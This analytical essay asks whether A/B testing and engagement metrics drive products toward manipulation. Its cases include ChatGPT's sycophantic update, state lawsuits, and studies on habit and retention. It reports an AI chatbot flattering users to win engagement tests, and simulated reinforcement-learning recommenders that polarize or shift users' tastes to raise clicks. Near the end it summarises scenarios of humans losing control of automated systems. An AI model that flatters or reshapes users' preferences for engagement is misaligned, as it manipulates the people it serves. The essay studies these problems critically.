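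Later models improved. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it much better in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

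Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

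An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find the product useful, and that it aims for "healthy engagement". Another spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems. The company thus kept measures that had favoured HH and added checks around them. Better behaviour in GPT-5 suggests that the checks have some effect. But it does not show whether OpenAI would now refuse to launch a model that won its A/B tests but worried its testers, as it should have done in April.

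### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made false claims about ChatGPT's safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that a "uniquely sycophantic" design draws people in to maximize their time on ChatGPT and encourages compulsive use by minors.

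These claims concern the purpose of the design more than the tests behind it. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) both describe an agreeable, engaging design without mentioning an A/B test. Florida sued in June. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users to prolong conversations, because longer ones produce more data and make purchases more likely.

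OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. No court has established the states' allegations, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that they may all predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a private suit over the suicide of Alice Carrier, makes a stronger claim about intent. It alleges that OpenAI specifically designed GPT-4o to hold sycophantic conversations that would keep users hooked. The published history of HH looks more like recklessness about how to increase use than a plan to flatter people. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, but despite its testers' doubts it launched a version that users liked. Carroll and colleagues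 cite a view on which recklessness can be enough for manipulation.

Internal records could show which description is right. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to a source quoted in Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The most useful would be the A/B results and sycophancy scores for every candidate in the April update. If OpenAI has kept the models, investigators could still produce the sycophancy scores by putting the same questions to HH and the candidates it beat.

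## Does judging by retention protect users?

OpenAI defended its attention to return visits by saying that people come back to products they find useful. The same idea supports a broader defence of A/B testing. A misleading headline gets a click today, but someone who keeps feeling cheated will eventually stop opening the app. A company that judges changes by who still uses the app a year later will therefore drop such headlines, even if it cares only about revenue, while a company that judges by clicks will keep them.

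This defence doesn't require managers to measure well-being or agree on what manipulation is. Users apply their own standards, including ones that no metric records, and leave if the product falls short. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, lists long-term retention among the clear signals of what users value, along with survey answers and the settings people choose. It classes clicks, likes and watch time as ambiguous.

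### Fewer notifications, more use

A Facebook test that ran for more than a year supports the claim that judging by retention protects users. The company sent one group only the relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. A company that decided after the initial fall would have rejected the change.

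One plausible explanation resembles ads blindness. People who get many worthless notifications learn to ignore them all, and may need months to notice that the remaining ones are worth opening. However, the result comes from Facebook's own analysts, and it concerns time spent, which can rise without more people staying.

Meta can also anticipate annoyance directly. Its *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists, among the software's predictions, how likely a person is to turn off push notifications.

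But a company that wants to send fewer notifications without losing engagement will cut them least for the people whose behaviour depends on them most. Meta (2022) describes looking for very active Instagram users who would see the same stories without a daily digest, so that it could send them fewer notifications. Its engineers wanted to avoid choosing people who were active because of the notifications, since those people might then use Instagram less.

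Some users who respond to notifications may need relief from them. According to *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who reported problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. The difference was small compared with the variation among users (0.15 standard deviations). The notifications also may not have caused the problem, because people who comment a lot get more replies, and therefore more notifications.

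### Quality and retention

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also supports the defence, with evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants generally believed that giving weight to the quality of posts or videos increases long-term retention, even though many had found that high-quality items get less engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout. Facebook's removal of quality terms and Google's cut in mobile ads, both described earlier, provide similar evidence.

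Companies have other reasons to value quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, so retention alone may not explain why they keep quality terms in their rankings. Judging by retention also favours ranking by predicted engagement. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on a roughly chronological feed for months or years spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In 2020 experiments, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A company guided by retention would therefore rank mainly by predicted engagement and add some correction for quality.

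Reversals like YouTube's also seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 report in which Microsoft found no experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Perhaps few changes exploit users badly enough to drive them away. Or perhaps exploited users stay, in which case a long test would approve the same designs as a short one.

### Habit and self-control

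People may keep using an app because they have formed a habit or find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both effects in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

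The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. In a separate random draw, they chose a group to receive a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and people usually could not override a limit on the spot.

| Treatment and period | Change in daily use |
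|---|---|
| Bonus, during the three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (−39%) |
| Bonus, first three weeks after payment ended | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, following three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Limit tool, average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (−16%) |

The weeks after the bonus work like the post-period in Google's ad experiments. Both groups again had the same apps and no payment, so the remaining difference came from what people had got used to. If habits grow as readily as they fade, a design that adds an hour of daily use for three weeks would leave people using the apps about 20 minutes more per day afterwards, which a company would record as a lasting gain.

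The limit tool shows that people did not want all of that use. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the study. On average, they would have given up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is about twice the measured effect of the limits because, in the model, each unwanted hour also strengthens the habit. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the share at about one-third.

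The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, such as linear demand. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. Surveys guided them through choosing limits, which probably made the tool more effective. The experiment doesn't show which features of the apps weakened people's self-control, or whether A/B tests had selected those features.

The study does show a weakness in the defence of retention, because a woman who spends two hours on Instagram but would have preferred 90 minutes counts as an active user either way. Participants used the apps more than they wanted even though they were largely aware of the problem. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and participants correctly predicted that a temporary cut would have lasting effects.

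### A longer session can be a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how engagement can rise while users become worse off. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Even a well-meaning host can misread the guest, and the researchers likewise assume in their model that the platform wants only to make its users happy.

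In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and her welfare is what the considered self gets from a visit. She goes through a stream of items, each worth v̄ on average to her considered self, but each item takes time that would be worth W to her if she did something else. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she is done, and further items are worth nothing to her. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, which then takes the next one automatically. She can decide to leave only when this doesn't happen.

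She therefore sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she values, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. If she visits at all, then

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| Design | q | p | Valued items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +9 |
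| More that she values | 0.923 | 0.50 | 13 | 1 | 14 | +12 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +6 |
| Much more tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | +1 |
| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 if she visited | −1.5 |

The second and third designs lengthen sessions equally, so an A/B test on session length can't distinguish them, even though one makes her better off and the other worse off. The fourth design makes sessions much longer and leaves her almost no benefit. With the fifth, visiting would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

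Retention is a better measure than session length when users differ. Suppose v̄ is spread evenly between 1 and 3 across potential users, and each visits only if her net value is positive. Then 95% use the current feed, 96% use the version with more of what they value, and 80% use the tempting version. A company that counted active users would correctly choose the version with more of what users value and reject the tempting one, as defenders of retention claim.

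But this protection depends on the model's assumption that the considered self always decides whether to open the app. Participants in the Allcott experiment reported using their phones mindlessly, and both treatments reduced this. A badge or an evening message can also prompt an impulsive visit. If it does, some people who would have stayed away will keep returning, and the tempting design may pass the retention test as well.

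### Tweets people read but don't ask for

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a real ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated tweets from both sets in random order and were not told to choose between two feeds.

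People said they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted to see the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents, compared with 38%. The algorithm's selection also made readers feel worse about their own political opponents.

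The study compares engagement ranking with stated preferences and does not measure retention, so it can't show whether people who disliked the political tweets eventually left. Other evidence suggests that Twitter would have lost activity by switching to the chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running group of users with that feed who saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than others. The two results come from different samples and times, but they suggest that a large gain in use can accompany a very small gain in what people say they want.

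Ranking by stated preferences has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues tried it on roughly 20 tweets per person, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because the ranking removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

### Staying because everyone else does

A person may also use an app she wishes did not exist, because being the only one without it would be worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that looked for this among more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers first asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else continued as usual. TikTok users asked for $55 on average and Instagram users for $47.

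The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the same university if two-thirds of students there signed up. They asked each student whether they would want to be paid for this or would pay for it. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 to have everyone deactivated, themselves included, and Instagram users $6. By this measure, 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users would have been better off without the platform.

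These answers are consistent with each other if staying off a popular platform is costly. The benefit of using it is

(value of using it) − (value of not using it while others do)

and the platform's non-existence counts as zero. For TikTok, the averages imply −24 − (−79) = 55. Using it is worth −$24 to the average user, but being left out would be worth −$79, so she stays. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

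The students may not have taken the plan entirely seriously, although they put its chances at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were more negative about the platforms. Hostility to technology companies does not seem to explain the result, because the same questions about map apps produced a large positive value. Brookings, a think tank, points out that the finding covers only the college students in the experiment.

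An A/B test that randomizes individual users can't detect such a trap, because it changes the app for some people while their friends keep using it, as in the students' first question. A company can also raise retention by making it more painful not to use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone owners that a friend has a different phone. Such a feature can increase demand without making the product better for its owners.

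### When the product changes what people want

Suppose a man joins a video app to watch cooking videos and after a year mostly watches political quarrels. If he opens the app every day, he counts as a success, just as he would if he had come to love opera instead. Retention does not measure whether he changed for good reasons or under gradual pressure, or whether his earlier self would have approved.

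There is little direct evidence that platforms cause lasting changes of this kind. The Allcott experiment shows that past use affects later app use, but not that it changes what people believe or care about. Milli and colleagues found that readers felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet. They also cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on such feelings over periods of up to three months. That study could not detect changes that affect everyone, such as creators learning to post angrier material because the algorithm rewards it.

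### What users notice and can escape

A retention test can therefore screen out a manipulative design if people notice the harm, connect it to the product, and can easily leave before the test ends. Clickbait, excessive advertising and too many irrelevant notifications often meet these conditions. Games that press players for money until they quit also often meet them, provided the test lasts long enough.

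The protection fails where a design weakens one of these conditions. A difficult cancellation process keeps people who have decided to leave. Habit makes leaving harder, and a social trap makes leaving worse than staying unless others leave too. Someone whose sleep slowly worsens may never blame the app. Severe harm to a few people also hardly moves an average, as noted for ChatGPT's HH update. Leaving also helps less if the alternatives have copied the design.

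People may not use even an easy remedy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document reporting that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Settled preferences can't explain such a large difference, so a company can't assume that people who leave a setting alone are happy with it.

Other users adapt instead of leaving. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a music player and 750 participants. People told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half of participants said they tried to steer recommendations on real platforms, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. If these people stay, retention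 does not measure their effort.

### Surveys as a second test

A company can address some of these gaps by surveying users and refusing to launch changes that worsen their answers. The simplest surveys ask about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used such questions. They train a model on the answers to predict how other users would answer, and use the predictions in ranking. When Facebook did this for political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

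The predictions are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with real answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on wording, and "Does this post make you angry?" often gets very different answers from "Would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also pick the question that gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees claim that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

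Questions about life satisfaction or general well-being come closer to what critics care about, but product changes rarely move the answers. Ranking changes typically shift them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in well-being from a six-month holdout. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a survey needs about

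n = 15.7 / d²

answers in each arm. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 answers, which a large platform can easily collect. But suppose 50 launches together lower well-being by that amount. The average launch lowers it by 0.001, and detecting that would take 15.7 million answers per arm. Broad surveys are therefore much better suited to holdouts from many launches than to deciding on each launch separately.

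Narrower questions can detect effects in ordinary tests. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, although general well-being did not change. Meta has asked users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week. A company could use such questions as guardrails if the test is large enough to rule out a meaningful worsening.

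The timing of a question affects its value as a check. HH did well when users rated its answers on the spot, so more ratings of that kind would not have exposed the flattery. Asking users weeks later whether they regret the time they spent, or feel they have lost control over it, addresses the conflict between the two selves more directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 guidance on long-term user value recommends external surveys of regret to check whether platforms serve users' lasting preferences. Such surveys can still miss people whose preferences the product has changed, because they may sincerely report no regret.

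A survey shown inside the app, like the one of Facebook users with and without ads, also misses everyone who has left. Researchers could avoid this by emailing or phoning everyone originally assigned to each arm, whether or not they still have an account. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Audits that included later questions about regret, social pressure and loss of control could detect harm among people who stay as well as those who leave.

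## Can human-run selection replace reinforcement learning in the argument?

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling advanced AI, Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already manipulate people. These algorithms are typically designed to maximize the probability that a user clicks. Russell says such an algorithm will change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than look for items they like, because predictable users are easier to supply with things to click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making people more extreme can increase clicks. He blames this process for a resurgence of fascism, and asks what a really intelligent algorithm could do if a few lines of code can do this much.

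Russell allows that the code may have had "a helping hand from some humans". If that help came from people who ran A/B tests and kept the winners, his example might still hold even if the algorithm optimized only for the next click.

### Objections to Russell's claim

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard. Any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with noise, and with the gain from showing people what they already like. zdgroff also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its later videos, but she may have wanted videos like that all along.

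The replies contained little evidence. One commenter pointed to stories of people transformed by watching Fox News. A more specific reply cited Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. That algorithm counts later rewards, so in theory it could earn more reward by changing users, but the commenter could not tell whether a myopic algorithm would have done just as well.

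Another commenter preferred a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and watching it may make them more extreme. Both explanations predict the same feed unless extreme content stops changing people's views. In that case, Russell's algorithm would lose an incentive to show it, while a simple click maximizer would show it as often as before. The remedies also differ, because shortening the algorithm's horizon would remove the incentive Russell describes but would not stop an algorithm from showing whatever gets clicks today.

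The learner's short time horizon is the most serious problem for Russell's argument. One defender replied that the pressure he describes follows if people's preferences are malleable and the algorithm is strong enough to detect this. But a learner trained only on the next click isn't rewarded for the clicks a changed user makes next month, so training doesn't push it to exploit that malleability. Making users more predictable also doesn't by itself increase clicks, since a user who predictably ignores everything never clicks.

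### When the recommender plans ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender with a long horizon. It offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, a rule loosely based on studies of social media. They trained the recommender by Q-learning on five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

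With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing which articles they would click. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This made them more partisan, and the recommender then exploited that by recommending left-wing articles. It polarized every type of user except centrists.

Whether such a plan pays depends on how easily people change. One of the simulated users initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose, to simplify the rule, that each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing ones by a fixed factor. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Starting with seven right-wing articles would bring 13.6 clicks if the factor is 1.05, but only 11.3 if it is 1.02. With H articles in total, even one provocation pays only if the factor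 is above

1 + 0.75 / (H − 1)

which is about 1.026 for 30 articles. For 1,000 articles it is only 1.00075, provided the change in her lasts that long. zdgroff's doubt is therefore well founded for short sessions, but a learner that optimizes over months could profit from very small changes.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. The simulated users have tastes that can drift, and they choose less randomly when their tastes are near certain points, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers measured engagement and then asked how much users would have valued the same items if their tastes had not changed, or had changed only as they would under random recommendations.

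| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that users would originally have found worthless. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to their original tastes.

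Both simulations show that a learner with a long horizon can exploit people who are easy to change. Neither is evidence that real people are this easy to change, because the researchers programmed how the simulated users react. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the learner would act on its incentive to change users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

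### The argument with selection in the learner's place

A long horizon could also come from outside the learner. In their paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues mention that retraining and tuning short-term models might create pressure towards long-term manipulation that raises profits. Krueger and colleagues, as described earlier, produced such far-sighted behaviour in simulations by copying the best learners. Applied to an A/B testing programme, the argument needs five premises:

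- Designs can change users.
- The metric that decides launches registers the change as a gain.
- People or models propose manipulative candidates.
- Selection in favour of these candidates outweighs noise.
- Nobody vetoes the winners.

If all five hold, the programme will tend to launch manipulative designs, even if every algorithm in the product is myopic and nobody in the company wants to manipulate anyone.

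**Designs can change users.** This is well supported for habits and attention. Google's users learned to ignore ads, heavier advertising gradually drove away Pandora listeners, and people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use their phones less kept using them less after the payments ended. Russell's example requires lasting changes in political views or values, for which there is much less evidence. zdgroff suggested giving recommendations to one group and withholding them from another, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. Google used the same logic to isolate what users had learned about ads. Such an experiment would show whether recommendations change people, but not whether an algorithm chose the recommendations for that reason.

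The selection argument also doesn't require deep changes in what people want. A confusing cancellation page raises retention even if it leaves every subscriber's preferences unchanged.

**The metric registers the change as a gain** for some designs but not for others. A test can directly reward only effects that begin while users remain in the same arm, although a surrogate index can estimate later ones. The effect must also raise the metric. Irrelevant notifications and excessive ads eventually reduced use, so a long enough test would have rejected them. Designs that form unwanted habits or make leaving harder can look like improvements for as long as the company measures them.

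**People or models clearly do propose manipulative candidates**, though nobody knows how often. Carroll and colleagues note that designers generally craft deceptive interfaces by hand to exploit cognitive biases. One example is a subscription that is very easy to start but much harder to cancel. The inner loop can also supply manipulative candidates without anyone noticing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may have learned that angry or sensational posts get clicks, and placed such posts higher. This requires only a one-step horizon. Social media companies have since had to demote clickbait explicitly.

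Selection can outweigh noise when a single change has a large effect. Making cancellation much harder, for example, can have an effect large enough for a modest test to detect. It is less certain that tiny gains in retention accumulate over time. Almost all of the measured variation in Bing's long-run metrics was noise. Whether many small launches push an unmeasured trait in a harmful direction depends on the trait's correlation with the metric, as in the example of a thousand tests. No public data establish the size or sign of that correlation for traits such as pressure to check an app.

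Companies do veto winning variants, but unreliably. OpenAI launched the HH version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days after users complained. When Facebook made its launch decision, it weakened a protection because of concern about sessions. A reviewer is most likely to catch a design that looks wrong on its own, and has little chance of noticing a small increase in pressure that is one of 83.

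These premises are most convincing for large, fast effects on behaviour that benefit the company and that users can't easily escape, such as those of unclear sign-up pages and difficult cancellations. They are least convincing for a slow shift towards political extremism. Human-run selection can therefore replace the learner in a general argument that optimization leads to exploitation, but not in Russell's particular example.

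### What reinforcement learning adds

The two kinds of optimization differ in ways that affect what each can find.

| | Selection by A/B test | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Usually weeks, or longer with holdouts and surrogate indices | Set by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for 37% |
| Number of candidates | Up to thousands a year, each of which somebody must propose | Many small adjustments to a policy, which can choose again at every step |
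| Tailoring to the individual | One average result per arm | A separate choice for each recorded user state |
| Speed | Days to months per result | Often hours to train on existing logs, or continuous updating |
| Credit assignment | One result for a whole design, but from a randomized comparison | Spreads credit over a sequence of actions, with difficulty when rewards are delayed |
| Human veto | People can inspect each change before launch | People can inspect the reward and test the trained policy, but not each recommendation |

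Credit assignment means working out which decisions produced a result. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That single bit of information has to be divided among millions or billions of decisions, so nobody can tell which mattered. Competition among many firms could in principle find the good decisions, since survivors would be more likely to have made them. But this would be slow, and Gwern argues it mostly fails in practice because successful firms can't reliably copy themselves. A new division may inherit nothing that made its parent successful.

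A/B testing removes both obstacles. It gives a separate result for each change, and software can deliver an exact copy of the winning design to every user. A testing programme can therefore adapt much faster than an industry where selection happens only through bankruptcies.

Human-run selection still can't identify which parts of a design worked. If an arm contains 30 messages, the test gives one result for the whole series. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, each of 30 recommendations could come from three sources, so there were 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible sequences. Even 100,000 tests a year would cover only a negligible fraction of them. Q-learning avoids this search by estimating the value of each next step from the user's current state.

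An engineer can also avoid it by thinking of the strategy themselves. "Start new users with articles that will annoy them" is a single candidate, and one test could show that it raises clicks over the following month. Selection would then find the same kind of strategy as the long-horizon learner, but only because a person had supplied it.

Gwern's essay also gives a reason to want an outer loop. A fast inner process can become very good at optimizing the wrong thing, and a slower outer process that depends on real outcomes, such as survival or bankruptcy, corrects it. Long-term retention can play this role when a ranking model promotes too much clickbait. However, retention is a real outcome for the company but only a proxy for what benefits its users, so selecting on it will also preserve features that keep users coming back against their own interests.

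Companies can use human-run selection and reinforcement learning together. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering a switch to long-term metrics and more powerful reinforcement learning, and one original motive was to reduce clickbait. A/B tests then compare the resulting recommenders. In that case, selection helps to choose which long-horizon learner reaches users, but doesn't replace the learner.

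### Will exploitative designs accumulate?

A product accumulates exploitative designs if the company launches them faster than it removes them. The number launched each year is

L = N × q × a × (1 − v)

where N is the number of tests, q the share that involve an exploitative candidate, a the share of those candidates that pass, and v the share of passing ones that somebody vetoes. With 10,000 tests, q = 2%, a = 10% and v = 50%, the company launches 10 exploitative designs a year. If it also removes a fraction r of the existing ones each year, the number in the product levels off at L / r. That is 50 designs if it removes a fifth of them each year, and 20 if it removes half.

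These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that exploitative designs can build up even if the tests select against them. If they pass at half the rate of harmless designs, they make up a smaller share of launches than of proposals, but their number in the product can still grow. Strong selection in their favor makes the problem worse, and reliably removing old designs limits it.

Removing an exploitative design usually requires somebody to detect the harm. Google cut its mobile ads after measuring ads blindness, OpenAI withdrew HH after public complaints, and Amazon agreed to simplify Prime cancellation after the government sued. Designs have no comparable route to removal when no metric records their harm and no single user can trace it to them. There is therefore good support for the conclusion that exploitative designs can accumulate, for particular products and kinds of harm. No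 company has published how often it launches and removes such designs, so the stronger claim that they will accumulate in every testing programme is not well supported.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) predicts that such correction will eventually fail across society. He writes that trial and error is good at finding ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. For a while, people notice the problems, improve their proxies and add restrictions. But as systems grow more complex, correcting them also comes to depend on trial and error with easily measured goals. Christiano expects profit-seeking companies to end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and stealing.

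The history of A/B testing fits the early part of this account well. OpenAI's user ratings were a better measure of whether people liked an answer than of whether it was good for them, and the company added sycophancy evaluations after this proxy failed. But this and other corrections have worked at least partly, and the record of A/B tests doesn't show that such corrections must eventually stop working.

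In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step, which is why removing one bad design or one careless manager may not be enough. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the leader may change several times on the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, says that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such processes better than the people or firms that fill them.

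In a testing programme, if one engineer refuses to write the evening notification, another team with the same retention target may propose it next month. Changing the target or the launch rule would then achieve more than persuading individual engineers. Competition between companies has a similar effect when users or investors favour the app with higher engagement.

In Critch's own, far more extreme scenarios, automated companies compete to produce more until people lose control of them and eventually die out. A/B tests of notifications provide no evidence for that outcome, but they show on a small scale how a measured target can keep pushing a product in one direction while the people who work on it change. The push is weaker than his restaurant example implies, because one executive can still change a company's metric or cancel a launch.

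### Can selection plan against one person?

The more alarming version of Russell's argument is that an optimizing system will plan a series of steps to change a particular person. Selection among designs provides much weaker support for this version.

*Selection vs Control*, a post by Abram Demski, divides optimization into two types. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and corrects itself on the way. It can't go back and try another, and each decision affects what it can do next. Demski treats the distinction as rough. His main borderline case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The options stay the same throughout, as in selection, but every choice brings a real gain or loss, as in control.

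An A/B testing programme is also a mixture. It tries several designs at once and keeps the best, but real users are also exposed to the losing arms, and each launch changes the product and the people in the next test. An ordinary test does no planning for an individual user, however. It assigns her to an arm at random and adds her behaviour to an average. Ignoring Tuesday's message doesn't change what she gets on Wednesday.

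The winning design, however, can react to one person over several steps. Suppose a company tests a rule for bringing people back. After two days away, the user gets a reminder. If she ignores it, she gets a photo of a friend on the fourth day, and if she still doesn't return, a warning on the seventh day that she will lose her streak of daily visits. This is a control process, like a thermostat. It may pressure her quite effectively, but it doesn't model her or invent new steps when the old ones fail. An engineer wrote the plan, and the test confirmed that it worked on average.

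Demski points out that search often produces effective controllers, as when evolution produces a plant that responds to light and water in complicated ways without planning. He suggests that such controllers might cause severe problems, but not through explicitly planned betrayal. A testing programme could likewise fill a product with rules that together put heavy pressure on users, although no part of the product plans this.

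Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a stricter test, under which a recommender exploits its influence over users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The same comparison can be applied to the whole testing programme. If notifications created no habits, some of the current designs would not have won their tests, so the programme does exploit its influence in this sense. But it adjusts to what works on people in general, and only as fast as new tests finish, so it doesn't respond when the rule for bringing people back stops working on one user.

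Selection can lead to plans for individual users if it chooses among systems that already make them. A company could test several recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, each with a detailed record of every user, and launch the one with the highest retention. The winner might be the best at changing people step by step. This supports the alarming conclusion, but the argument then depends on a long-horizon learner again.

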